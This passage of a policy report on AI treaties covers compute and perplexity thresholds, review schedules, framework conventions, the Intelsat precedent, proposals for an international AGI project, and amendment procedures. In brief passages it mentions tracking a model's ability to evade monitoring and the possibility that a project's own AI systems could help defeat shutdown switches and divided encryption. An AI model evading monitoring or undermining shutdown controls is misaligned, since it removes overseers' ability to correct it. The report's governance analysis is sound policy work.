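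Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,050, one that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of 0.81, while one that uses 1,500 tokens has an average of 0.70. The second would be on the edge of Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely solve this, but the companies would still need to use the same test text and show that none of their models had trained on it.

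Kaplan would track three measures besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit that applied as soon as any of the four passed its threshold would be much harder to evade than a limit on loss alone, because a developer would have to distort all four. It would also produce more false alarms: if four independent indicators each wrongly flagged one safe model in 10, together they would flag about a third.

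So far both companies are discussing commitments that developers would adopt themselves. A treaty would require inspectors to run the test on a rival's most valuable model, using text its developer had never seen, and Chinese companies to publish or disclose the same figures. Perplexity looks useful as an early warning alongside other measurements, but too easy to manipulate to be the sole basis of a binding limit between governments.

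### Who supplies the evidence

Two companies cannot decide by themselves which indicators to trust, because each knows how a given limit would affect its own plans. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think governments needed a shared scientific understanding to make the progress they have on climate change and biodiversity. Two international bodies are meant to provide a similar understanding of AI.

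The *International AI Safety Report* is the more established. The British government commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and people from 33 countries contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates came out in autumn 2025, and the second edition in February 2026. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Because it mostly reviews published work, it depends on what developers choose to reveal, and some of its evidence is months old when the report is published.

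The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate from the United Nations. Member states promised to create it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set its terms in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and produce an annual summary that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel has more formal legitimacy than the *International AI Safety Report* but a weaker connection to the United States, the country that matters most, because the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. An American government that rejected the panel would be unlikely to accept a treaty in which the panel's findings triggered a pause.

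Neither body tests individual models, so neither could determine whether a particular system had crossed a threshold. They are better suited to the first and last steps of the cycle, judging whether an indicator still tracks danger and whether an earlier rule change had the expected effect. Safety institutes could do the testing in between. A treaty would have to assign these roles explicitly, because no government currently has to act on either body's reports.

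### Comparing the clocks

An annual report is quick by the standards of international science, but whether it is quick enough depends on how much AI changes between reviews. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Scher and colleagues, as noted earlier, cite a threefold annual fall in the computation needed for a given level of capability. If both trends continued, the changes between reviews would be as follows.

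| Time between reviews | Example | Growth in computing power sold per quarter | Fall in computation needed for a given capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Fastest revision of compute thresholds in the literature | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | Annual threshold meetings in Geneva | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 3 years | Review conferences in the MIRI draft | 16-fold | 27-fold |
| 5 years | Review conferences of the NPT | about 100-fold | about 240-fold |

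The two-month figure comes from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think thresholds might need revision as often as "every couple of months", according to Scholefield and colleagues. Growth in chip sales mainly affects how many companies and countries could break a cap, and therefore how much work inspectors have. Better algorithms affect what a model under the cap can do.

With three-yearly reviews and no emergency changes, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ at the first review to restore the original margin of safety. Negotiators could avoid most of this slippage by writing the trend into the treaty, so that the cap fell automatically by two-thirds each year. Reviews would then only correct the forecast. If the computation needed actually fell twofold a year instead of threefold, the cap would be 3.4 times too tight after three years, and if it fell fourfold, the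 cap would be 2.4 times too loose. Both errors are far smaller than the 27-fold error of a fixed cap. This schedule would not cope with a sudden jump, such as the one that came with the transformer, so the treaty would still need an emergency procedure. The schedule would also keep tightening the cap after the original reason for it had gone, unless a review stopped it.

Even annual meetings can be too slow for some dangers. If a dangerous ability appears at a random point in the year, the next meeting is on average six months away. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models at hacking, so by the time delegates met, anyone might be able to download a model with similar hacking ability. An agreement therefore needs a body that can act within days, alongside the slower one that sets policy.

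Very frequent changes would make it hard for companies to plan. They plan data centres years ahead, and a training run can take months. A developer that starts a legal run in March should know whether it will still be legal in June. A treaty could apply each new threshold only to runs that begin after it is announced, but companies that expected a lower cap would then rush to start. The pace of change also varies. Epoch AI estimates annual growth in chips at 2.5-fold, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, so negotiators who choose a review interval now should allow for it becoming too long or too short.

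### Whether adaptation weakens rules

Those who want firm early limits worry that rules which can change will mostly be loosened. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 gives them some support. It would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. Under the proposal, the duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into regulated products, the final deadline would be August 2028.

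That is adaptive in form, but the evidence behind it concerned whether paperwork was ready. Nobody had found that the systems were safer than legislators thought when they passed the Act. A treaty could have the same weakness if its members may relax a limit because compliance proves inconvenient. Drafters can reduce the risk by specifying in advance which kinds of evidence can justify loosening a rule.

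Procedures for revising a rule offer no protection if a government can abolish the rule. Scholefield and colleagues list three precedents for compute thresholds that officials can revise: the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, and a Californian bill. The governor of California vetoed the bill, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European threshold survives, and it is the only one that a legislature enacted into law. A treaty would be harder to revoke than an executive order, which is a good reason to make the limit binding even if its level is adjustable.

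A rule that can only become stricter would solve the problem of loosening, but governments that expected AI to turn out safer than feared would be reluctant to sign. A limit would also stay in place even if evidence showed it was pointless. OpenAI's proposal explicitly allows limits to loosen as safety methods improve, which is reasonable as long as someone other than the developer decides whether they have improved.

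Capture is the harder problem. Reuel and Undheim point out that most expertise on advanced AI is held by AI companies, which have interests of their own. The argument over perplexity shows how capture might happen without bad faith. Nearly all the relevant data came from the two developers, and each choice of metric would slow some methods of building AI more than others. A company that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would lose less from a limit on pretraining than one that relied on very large pretrained models. Regulators without their own measurements would have to choose between the companies' accounts.

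Frequent revision makes this worse in one respect, because lobbyists get another chance at every round and the public loses interest after the first. A fixed rule gives them only one chance, but if they succeed, the damage is hard to undo. Governments can make the later rounds harder to capture by paying for independent expertise. Reuel and Undheim suggest requiring that about 3% of AI investment go to governance and safety, and giving independent researchers public money and computing power. Placing outside evaluators inside the companies would also help, though less if the companies choose them and can dismiss them. A treaty could let the safety institutes choose the evaluators, and require companies to hand over the underlying measurements as well as their conclusions.

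## Signing now and leaving the permanent terms for later

Governments can adjust a cap only after they have agreed to one. If they can't agree yet, they can sign a framework convention and leave the limits to later protocols. Or they can sign an interim agreement, which imposes specific obligations at once and commits the parties to negotiate permanent ones by a set time or event. States have used both kinds of agreement for decades, with very uneven results.

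### Vienna and Montreal

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It required them to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer and to cooperate on research, but it did not require anyone to cut production. They had tried and failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States and its allies in the talks wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its own producers plenty of room to grow.

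The delegates asked the United Nations Environment Programme to continue work on a CFC protocol and to call a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. The parties could later tighten these limits through a faster procedure than ordinary amendment.

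The circumstances were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Substitutes looked achievable. The United States wanted a protocol, and the protocol's members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Governments moved quickly even though researchers had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole when the protocol was adopted.

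### The climate treaties

Climate negotiators followed the same two steps much more slowly. In the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, industrialised countries said they would aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but they accepted no binding limit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers all countries, but each chooses its own target.

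Villalobos and Maas compare how long such agreements took to enter into force after their parent conventions. The biodiversity treaties look much like the climate treaties.

| Framework convention | In force | Later agreement | In force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | 1988 | Montreal Protocol | 1989 | Under 4 months |
| Climate convention | 1994 | Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 11 years |
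| Climate convention | 1994 | Paris Agreement | 2016 | 22 years |
| Biodiversity convention | 1993 | Cartagena Protocol | 2003 | 10 years |
| Biodiversity convention | 1993 | Nagoya Protocol | 2014 | 21 years |

The delay on climate came from the difficulty of getting the largest emitters to accept what was negotiated, not from a lack of deadlines. In 1995 negotiators agreed to adopt what became the Kyoto Protocol by 1997, and in 2011 they agreed to adopt a new agreement by 2015. They met both deadlines. But Kyoto could enter into force only after it was ratified by industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36%, rejected it in 2001, partly because it set no limits for China and other developing countries. The protocol then depended on Russia, which did not ratify it until late 2004.

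The two problems also differed in scale. CFCs were a small group of products that companies could replace, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. AI resembles CFCs in its supply, because very few companies can make advanced chips, so a protocol on new chips would need the cooperation of only a handful of states. Its uses are more like those of fossil fuels, and a protocol on how hospitals, banks and armies may use AI would affect almost everyone and would probably take much longer.

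### Framework conventions for AI

Villalobos and Maas nevertheless think a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI. They expect that without one, the United States and its allies would write a light treaty on model safety that protects their lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, might respond with a rival treaty focused on sharing the benefits. A common framework would keep both groups in the same talks and assure each state a seat when the protocols are negotiated. It would also keep more options open than a detailed treaty signed in a hurry, which could leave states with poor rules for decades because they rarely manage to amend large multilateral treaties.

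The drawbacks are serious. Governments may do only the minimum the convention requires, or ratify it and then refuse to join its protocols. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states usually resort to a framework because they are deadlocked, and that the same deadlock will slow the protocols. An empty framework could even do harm by giving the impression that governments have AI under control and weakening the demand for something better.

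Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid in which states would accept detailed obligations immediately wherever they already agree and leave the rest to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach. It set detailed rules for moving waste across borders, and a later protocol covered who pays for damage. For AI, Villalobos and Maas would start with bans on the most dangerous systems and some way to verify compliance. If a full verification system is not feasible, the convention could begin with a basic one that the regular conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol.

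For the remaining terms, the convention could list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Judging by the climate talks, deadlines would produce texts but would not make the largest states ratify them. Another proposal is to encourage ratification directly by making access to members' markets, and to some of AI's benefits, conditional on compliance, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. This would work better on small states than on the United States or China, which supply many of the AI products that other countries want.

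The hybrid also assumes that states agree on something substantial. Villalobos and Maas point to United Nations resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to growing support for banning some types of system. The resolutions show that governments agree on broad descriptions of the AI they want, which is much less than agreeing on which systems to ban.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines what such a treaty could contain. It names nine possible protocols, on subjects that include access to AI tools, sharing the profits, concentrated power, persuasion and military use. Negotiators would give early priority to a protocol on public safety, because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. A core group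 of states could adopt it first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere. The outline sets no deadline for any of the nine. It also suggests leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that states can sign the convention sooner, but this makes an empty framework more likely.

The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules.
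- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence under common standards.
- Systems with higher but still tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could develop a system with unacceptable risk until better safety methods existed.

A political council would set the boundaries between tiers, with advice from a scientific commission. A separate agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance.

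This design partly postpones the choice between forms of agreement. If AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, national licences will cover nearly everything that needs regulating, and the laboratory will have little to do. If AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it, the laboratory will have a monopoly on the most advanced systems, and even its staff will have to hold back. States could sign without knowing which of these would happen, but they would have to accept that a council might later move their companies' most valuable products into a stricter tier.

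Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators use the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range when scientists disagree about a risk. Experts disagree so widely about superintelligence that this rule could put many future frontier systems into the top tier from the start. Governments would then fight in a technical committee over which estimates are reasonable, reopening the argument they had postponed.

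### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks and give people a way to challenge decisions when an AI system significantly affects their rights. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes how the negotiators chose to attract many countries instead of writing demanding rules.

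The negotiators argued most about private companies. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a country opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, insisted on covering them only if a country opted in. The Biden administration had little authority from Congress to regulate private AI, and it did not want to exempt companies openly from a human rights treaty. The American position largely won. The convention automatically covers public authorities and companies that work on their behalf, and each member decides how to deal with other companies but must declare its choice.

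The declarations so far show how much the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves open about private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and the European Union will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

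The two sides switched roles on national security. American negotiators wanted the convention to cover it, so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to discuss it, and the convention exempts national security. Governments also resisted detailed rules on early research, and members can largely choose how to carry out their obligations.

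The follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties, where the parties will discuss how they apply the convention and consider additions and amendments. Each party must send it a report within two years of joining. None of this can begin until the convention enters into force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention therefore needs at least four more ratifications, and at least three of those must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not one.

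The AI convention has not entered into force after two years, which is not unusual, since the Vienna Convention took three and a half. But the delegates at Vienna also set a date for a specific protocol, and the AI convention has no such timetable. Its negotiators gave up automatic coverage of companies largely to bring in the United States, which has signed but not ratified, so the concession has gained them little so far.

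### Intelsat

Countries can begin useful work under an interim agreement before they settle the permanent terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built such a system alone. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set one up with other countries, and COMSAT ordered the first satellite before those countries had agreed to anything.

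In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim terms for Intelsat, a shared communications satellite system. Each member's votes depended on how much it expected to use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those between the US mainland and Hawaii, Guam or Puerto Rico, which helped the United States get 60.1% of the votes. New members would reduce every founder's share, but together they could hold at most 17%, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

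This gave the United States a veto but not complete control. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%, so it needed support from some of the Europeans. If a dispute over certain subjects, such as budgets, contracts or launches, lasted more than 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

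In return, the Europeans got a requirement to renegotiate the terms. Under the interim agreement, Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the alternatives, and the United States had to call a conference. The agreement also set principles for the permanent terms, which had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments and give all parties a part in making policy.

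The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference met in February 1969. At a second conference in 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, eight and a half years after the interim terms. The new agreement capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. It also removed COMSAT as manager, with a transition until 1979, and let members set up separate regional systems through an agreed procedure.

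American negotiators had expected to lose influence, and they had good reasons to accept it. The United States was behind in the space race and wanted a quick success. It also wanted a system in place before new transatlantic cables made satellites less profitable, and before the telephone company AT&T built its own network, which would have served mainly rich countries. The decisions that mattered most to Washington came early, mainly the choice of satellites that stay above a fixed point on the Earth, which could serve developing countries with simpler and cheaper ground stations.

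Everyone also expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Its negotiators still tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The United States also continued to need its partners, because it needed other governments' permission for ground stations on their territory, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

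A country that led in AGI might instead expect its lead to grow and to stop needing partners. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for speed. But for now the United States depends on allies more than it did in 1964, because it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. So its partners have more bargaining power before AGI than the Europeans had over satellites, but perhaps much less afterwards.

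### An interim project to build AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty modelled on Intelsat. He tentatively favours such a project and expects many of the details to be wrong, but wants a concrete plan ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval, and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not automate much of AI research.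 Non-member countries that accepted the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Draft AGI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Manager or developer | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition | Companies under contract |
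| Rival systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a procedure | Large training runs need approval |
| Permanent terms | Required, after a report and a conference | In force | Due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The eight other founders would together hold 15%, and their support would bring the United States to 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. The United States could also block any major decision alone.

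The draft treaty lets companies buy shares but not vote, and MacAskill does not explain how to count the shares they hold. If companies bought the entire 23% available to non-founding members and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits that rule, and negotiators for the other founders would be wise to put it back.

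MacAskill takes seriously the danger that the United States might seize the project once it has AGI. His proposal would therefore put half the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require the consent of two-thirds of them. These safeguards are much stronger than Intelsat's, but the model has to run to be useful, and half the data centres would be in the United States, so the hardware there would have to keep the model secret from the government that controlled the buildings.

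The duty to agree on permanent terms is less developed than Intelsat's. The draft gives a deadline, and an expert committee can decide when the project has reached AGI. But the draft does not specify who must call a conference, what principles the permanent terms must follow, or what happens if the deadline passes without agreement.

### A one-month pause and a convention

MacAskill has also proposed a plan that needs no joint project. Experts would define in advance the point at which an intelligence explosion begins, guided by technical benchmarks, investment and economic data. A panel would decide when the world had reached that point. The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier development for one month at that point and to host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal models.

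The delegates would draft several treaties at once, covering further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and how to protect democracy when machines can replace soldiers and police. Ideally the panel would act before any country was far ahead, but late enough for leaders to believe that an intelligence explosion was near and for AI to help with the drafting. A single dramatic date might also get politicians to act when a gradual speed-up would not. If a month proved too short, the convention could extend the pause.

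MacAskill argues that even the leading country would have reasons to pause. Rivals would be less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it, and its political leaders might fear that an intelligence explosion could threaten them too. The country would also lose little by pausing if it was more than a month ahead. Most of the estimates in earlier sections suggest that the United States is more than a month ahead of China, though not by a wide margin.

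MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is for governments to write the rules now. The objection is that they would do so without the help of better AI or a clearer view of what was coming, and before as many people took the danger seriously. Planning a convention might also encourage early work, since lawyers often draft most of a new constitution before the delegates meet.

MacAskill is less convincing on enforcement. If the United States soon gained overwhelming power, it could ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill suggests that it might keep its word anyway, but this is only a hope. He also suggests that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a joint project for all further development, but the delegates would then have a month to set up something like the AGI project described above. By comparison, Intelsat's members took more than two years from their first conference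 to agree on the text of a satellite agreement.

The plan also suits only explosions that last for months or a few years. MacAskill thinks that speed is the most likely and that an automatic pause might help in a faster explosion. But if progress speeds up only gradually, the panel may never find a clear starting point, and governments may neglect the dangers that build up while they wait for one. The panel would be under great pressure, because its finding would halt the most valuable industry in the world. The next American president could drop a promised pause as easily as President Trump dropped the Biden administration's order on AI, unless Congress or a treaty made the pause binding.

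### When the provisional arrangement stays

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best-known case of a provisional arrangement that lasted. In 1947, 23 countries agreed on tariff cuts and trade rules while they were still negotiating the charter of a permanent International Trade Organization. They applied the GATT provisionally from January 1948 so that the tariff cuts would not have to wait for the charter. The charter never took effect, because the US Congress did not approve it and President Truman's administration stopped seeking approval in 1950. The GATT remained provisional for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995.

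The agreement's drafters had foreseen that the charter might not take effect. If it was not in force by the end of September 1949, the members had to meet before the end of the year and decide whether to amend, supplement or maintain the agreement. They could satisfy this requirement by deciding to leave the agreement unchanged.

The long provisional period had drawbacks. Members could keep older laws that conflicted with many of the GATT's rules, and some of those exemptions lasted for decades. A country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, and members did not properly fix this until they created the WTO. The GATT was still a considerable success. Its members cut tariffs in eight rounds of negotiation, and more than 100 other countries joined.

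The GATT could succeed without its permanent organisation because, unlike an empty framework convention, it contained real obligations from the start. If governments expect the second stage to fail, they should prefer an interim agreement with modest but binding limits over an ambitious framework with no binding limits.

However, a provisional AI treaty would become outdated faster than the GATT. A tariff limit has much the same effect after ten years, but algorithms improve every year, which lets developers train more capable models under a fixed cap on training computation. Governments that adopt an interim cap therefore need a working way to revise it, even if they expect to replace it soon.

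An interim project that builds AGI poses a different danger, because success could remove its need to renegotiate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over its AI systems' goals. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control systems that could automate almost the whole economy, build an army and perhaps disarm other countries without bloodshed. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could still choose to.

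Forethought considers this scenario serious but far from certain, since progress might be slow or competitors might soon catch up. It still recommends terms that are explicitly temporary and have a time limit, because people will design a better permanent arrangement after more thought and with the help of AI. It would also give each member a fixed share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

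Even without a takeover, the leading member may have no reason to finish the talks. Suppose the project's output is worth 100 units and members share it in proportion to their votes. The United States gets 52 units under the interim terms and would get 40 under permanent terms like Intelsat's. If the interim terms continue whenever talks fail, the United States keeps the extra 12 units for as long as it can prolong the talks. The GATT had the same weakness, because members could always choose to keep it.

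Negotiators could remove this incentive by deciding in advance what happens after the deadline. For example, the American share could fall automatically by 4 points a year until the members agreed on something else. The United States would then gain less from delay each year, and after three years its share would be down to 40% anyway. A clause that shut down the project would put more pressure on the United States, but it would also hurt the other members, so they might not dare to use it.

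The United States would face a different choice if it could seize the project. Suppose it would keep 90 units if it succeeded and get nothing if the other founders shut the project down first. Signing, which would give it 40 units, is then the better option only if the others have at least a 56% chance of stopping the seizure. The shutdown switches and the divided encryption would have to work at least that often, even though the project's own AI systems might by then be able to help defeat them.

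MacAskill sets the deadline up to five years after AGI, which would give the other founders better information but perhaps much less bargaining power to act on it. They could insist that the members settle voting shares, shutdown switches and the consequences of a missed deadline before the project trains any system close to AGI. They could leave the questions AI could help answer until later.

An interim limit on training avoids this particular risk, because the agreement itself gives nobody a decisive advantage while the parties negotiate. A country might cheat or stockpile chips in the meantime, but if inspections work, each side will still need the other's consent to set the permanent terms.

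## Changing the terms of a treaty in force

A cap on AI training will need changes while the treaty is in force, and negotiators can choose among several procedures for making them. The procedures differ in who votes, how long a change takes, and whether it binds a state that opposed it.

### Amendment

An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's text. If a treaty has no rule on amendment, the default rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* apply. Every party must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in the negotiation and the decision. An amendment binds only the states that join it, and the old text continues to apply between those states and the other parties.

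Suppose 50 countries have capped training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and 40 of them accept an amendment that lowers the cap to 10²⁴. The other ten may still train up to 10²⁵, and the 40 owe those ten only compliance with the old cap. The ten countries' refusal would matter little if none of them had large data centres, but the amendment would achieve almost nothing if one of them was the United States or China.

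The Vienna rules also let some parties change a treaty among themselves if the treaty doesn't prohibit it and the change respects the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose. Two rivals could therefore agree on a lower cap between themselves without waiting for the others. They probably couldn't lawfully agree on a higher one, because the other parties have a right to have the original cap respected.

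Many treaties replace these defaults with their own rules, which can be just as slow. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, needs two-thirds of its members to accept any change to its founding convention. It adopted an amendment about one of its committees in November 1991 (IMO, 1991), and the amendment took effect in December 2008. Another, adopted in 1993 (IMO, 1993), took nine years.

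Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment needs a majority of all the parties and no votes against. The amendment binds all the parties, including those that abstained, once every state that voted for it has ratified it.

### Adjustment

An adjustment changes a treaty's numbers or annexes through a faster procedure that can bind parties without new ratification. The best-known example, in Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), covers how much of each listed substance countries may produce or consume, and by what date.

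The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they can't, they may decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, as long as that majority includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, and it binds every party, with no way to opt out.

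The protocol originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users the most influence. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, which UNEP publishes, replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

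The first adjustments, also agreed in London, took effect about eight months later, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) reports almost the same interval for adjustments agreed in Vienna in December 1995.

Adding a new substance to the protocol requires an amendment. At their 1997 meeting the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, and the United Nations notified governments of both at the same time. The adjustments took effect six months after the notice, but the amendment did not take effect until November 1999, after enough parties had ratified it. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. It took effect in 2019, and the United States did not join until 2022.

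In an AI treaty designed this way, the parties could lower a training cap by adjustment. They would need an amendment to limit something the treaty didn't already cover, such as the computation a model uses when it answers.

### Tacit acceptance

Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The IMO introduced this procedure for its technical treaties after the older method failed. The 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, required two-thirds of governments to accept each change. The IMO's *Conventions* notes that governments adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances. IMO members had to write a new treaty in 1974 to include the amendments, and it took effect only in 1980.

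The IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004) describes the 1974 treaty's amendment rules. Two-thirds of the governments voting in a committee can adopt a change to most of the technical annex. The change counts as accepted after two years, or another period of at least one year chosen by the committee, unless more than a third of governments object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Once accepted, it takes effect six months later for all governments except those that objected. Changes to the main articles and the annex's first chapter still need acceptance by two-thirds of governments, and bind only those that accept them.

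If a government objects to a change, other governments need not recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matters the change covers, which could cause those ships trouble in foreign ports. The treaty also protects existing investments by normally applying changes to the structure of ships only to those built after the change takes effect.

The IMO says amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, but some take longer. Under a resolution published by the UK government (2020), a set of changes that governments agreed on in May 2016 did not count as accepted until July 2019.

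Letting countries opt out of a new lifeboat standard is tolerable, since a country that refuses it mainly endangers its own ships and passengers. But an opt-out would be a serious flaw in a cap on AI training, because the countries most likely to object would be those with the most advanced developers.

### Technical changes to annexes

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows faster changes to its lists of chemicals and to administrative and technical details in its annexes. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands, and an approved change binds all parties 180 days after the official notice. An unopposed change takes about a year. If a party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus, so an objection can delay a change without blocking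 it.

The first change to the lists of chemicals took longer. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok nerve agents to the most strictly controlled list after the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) report in *Updating the CWC* that the Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, less than three months after receiving it. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made a rival proposal and then objected to the first one just before the deadline. Russia eventually dropped the most disputed part of its proposal, and the conference approved both in November. According to the OPCW (2019), which runs the convention, the changes took effect in June 2020, more than 19 months after the first proposal.

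The actual delay was much longer. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but left them off the original list, partly to protect their intelligence sources and partly to avoid publicising a new kind of weapon. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if inspectors learned of a secret algorithm that made a cap too loose, because they would need to persuade governments to lower the cap without explaining the algorithm to everyone.

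Novichok weapons were already illegal, however, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its lists mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may check. Similarly, a general ban on superintelligence could remain in force even if a compute threshold became outdated, although inspectors would find the ban much harder to check than the threshold.

### Review conferences

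A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which the parties assess how a treaty is working and consider whether to change it. They usually decide by consensus, and the conference can't change the text by itself. Its conclusions can still affect how the treaty is interpreted, because under the Vienna rules anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences, held every five years, have produced non-binding measures to build confidence between members. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on a final document at their 2015 and 2022 conferences.

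| Procedure | Voting rule | Time | Whom the change binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment, Vienna default | Parties agree; each decides for itself | No limit | Only those that accept it |
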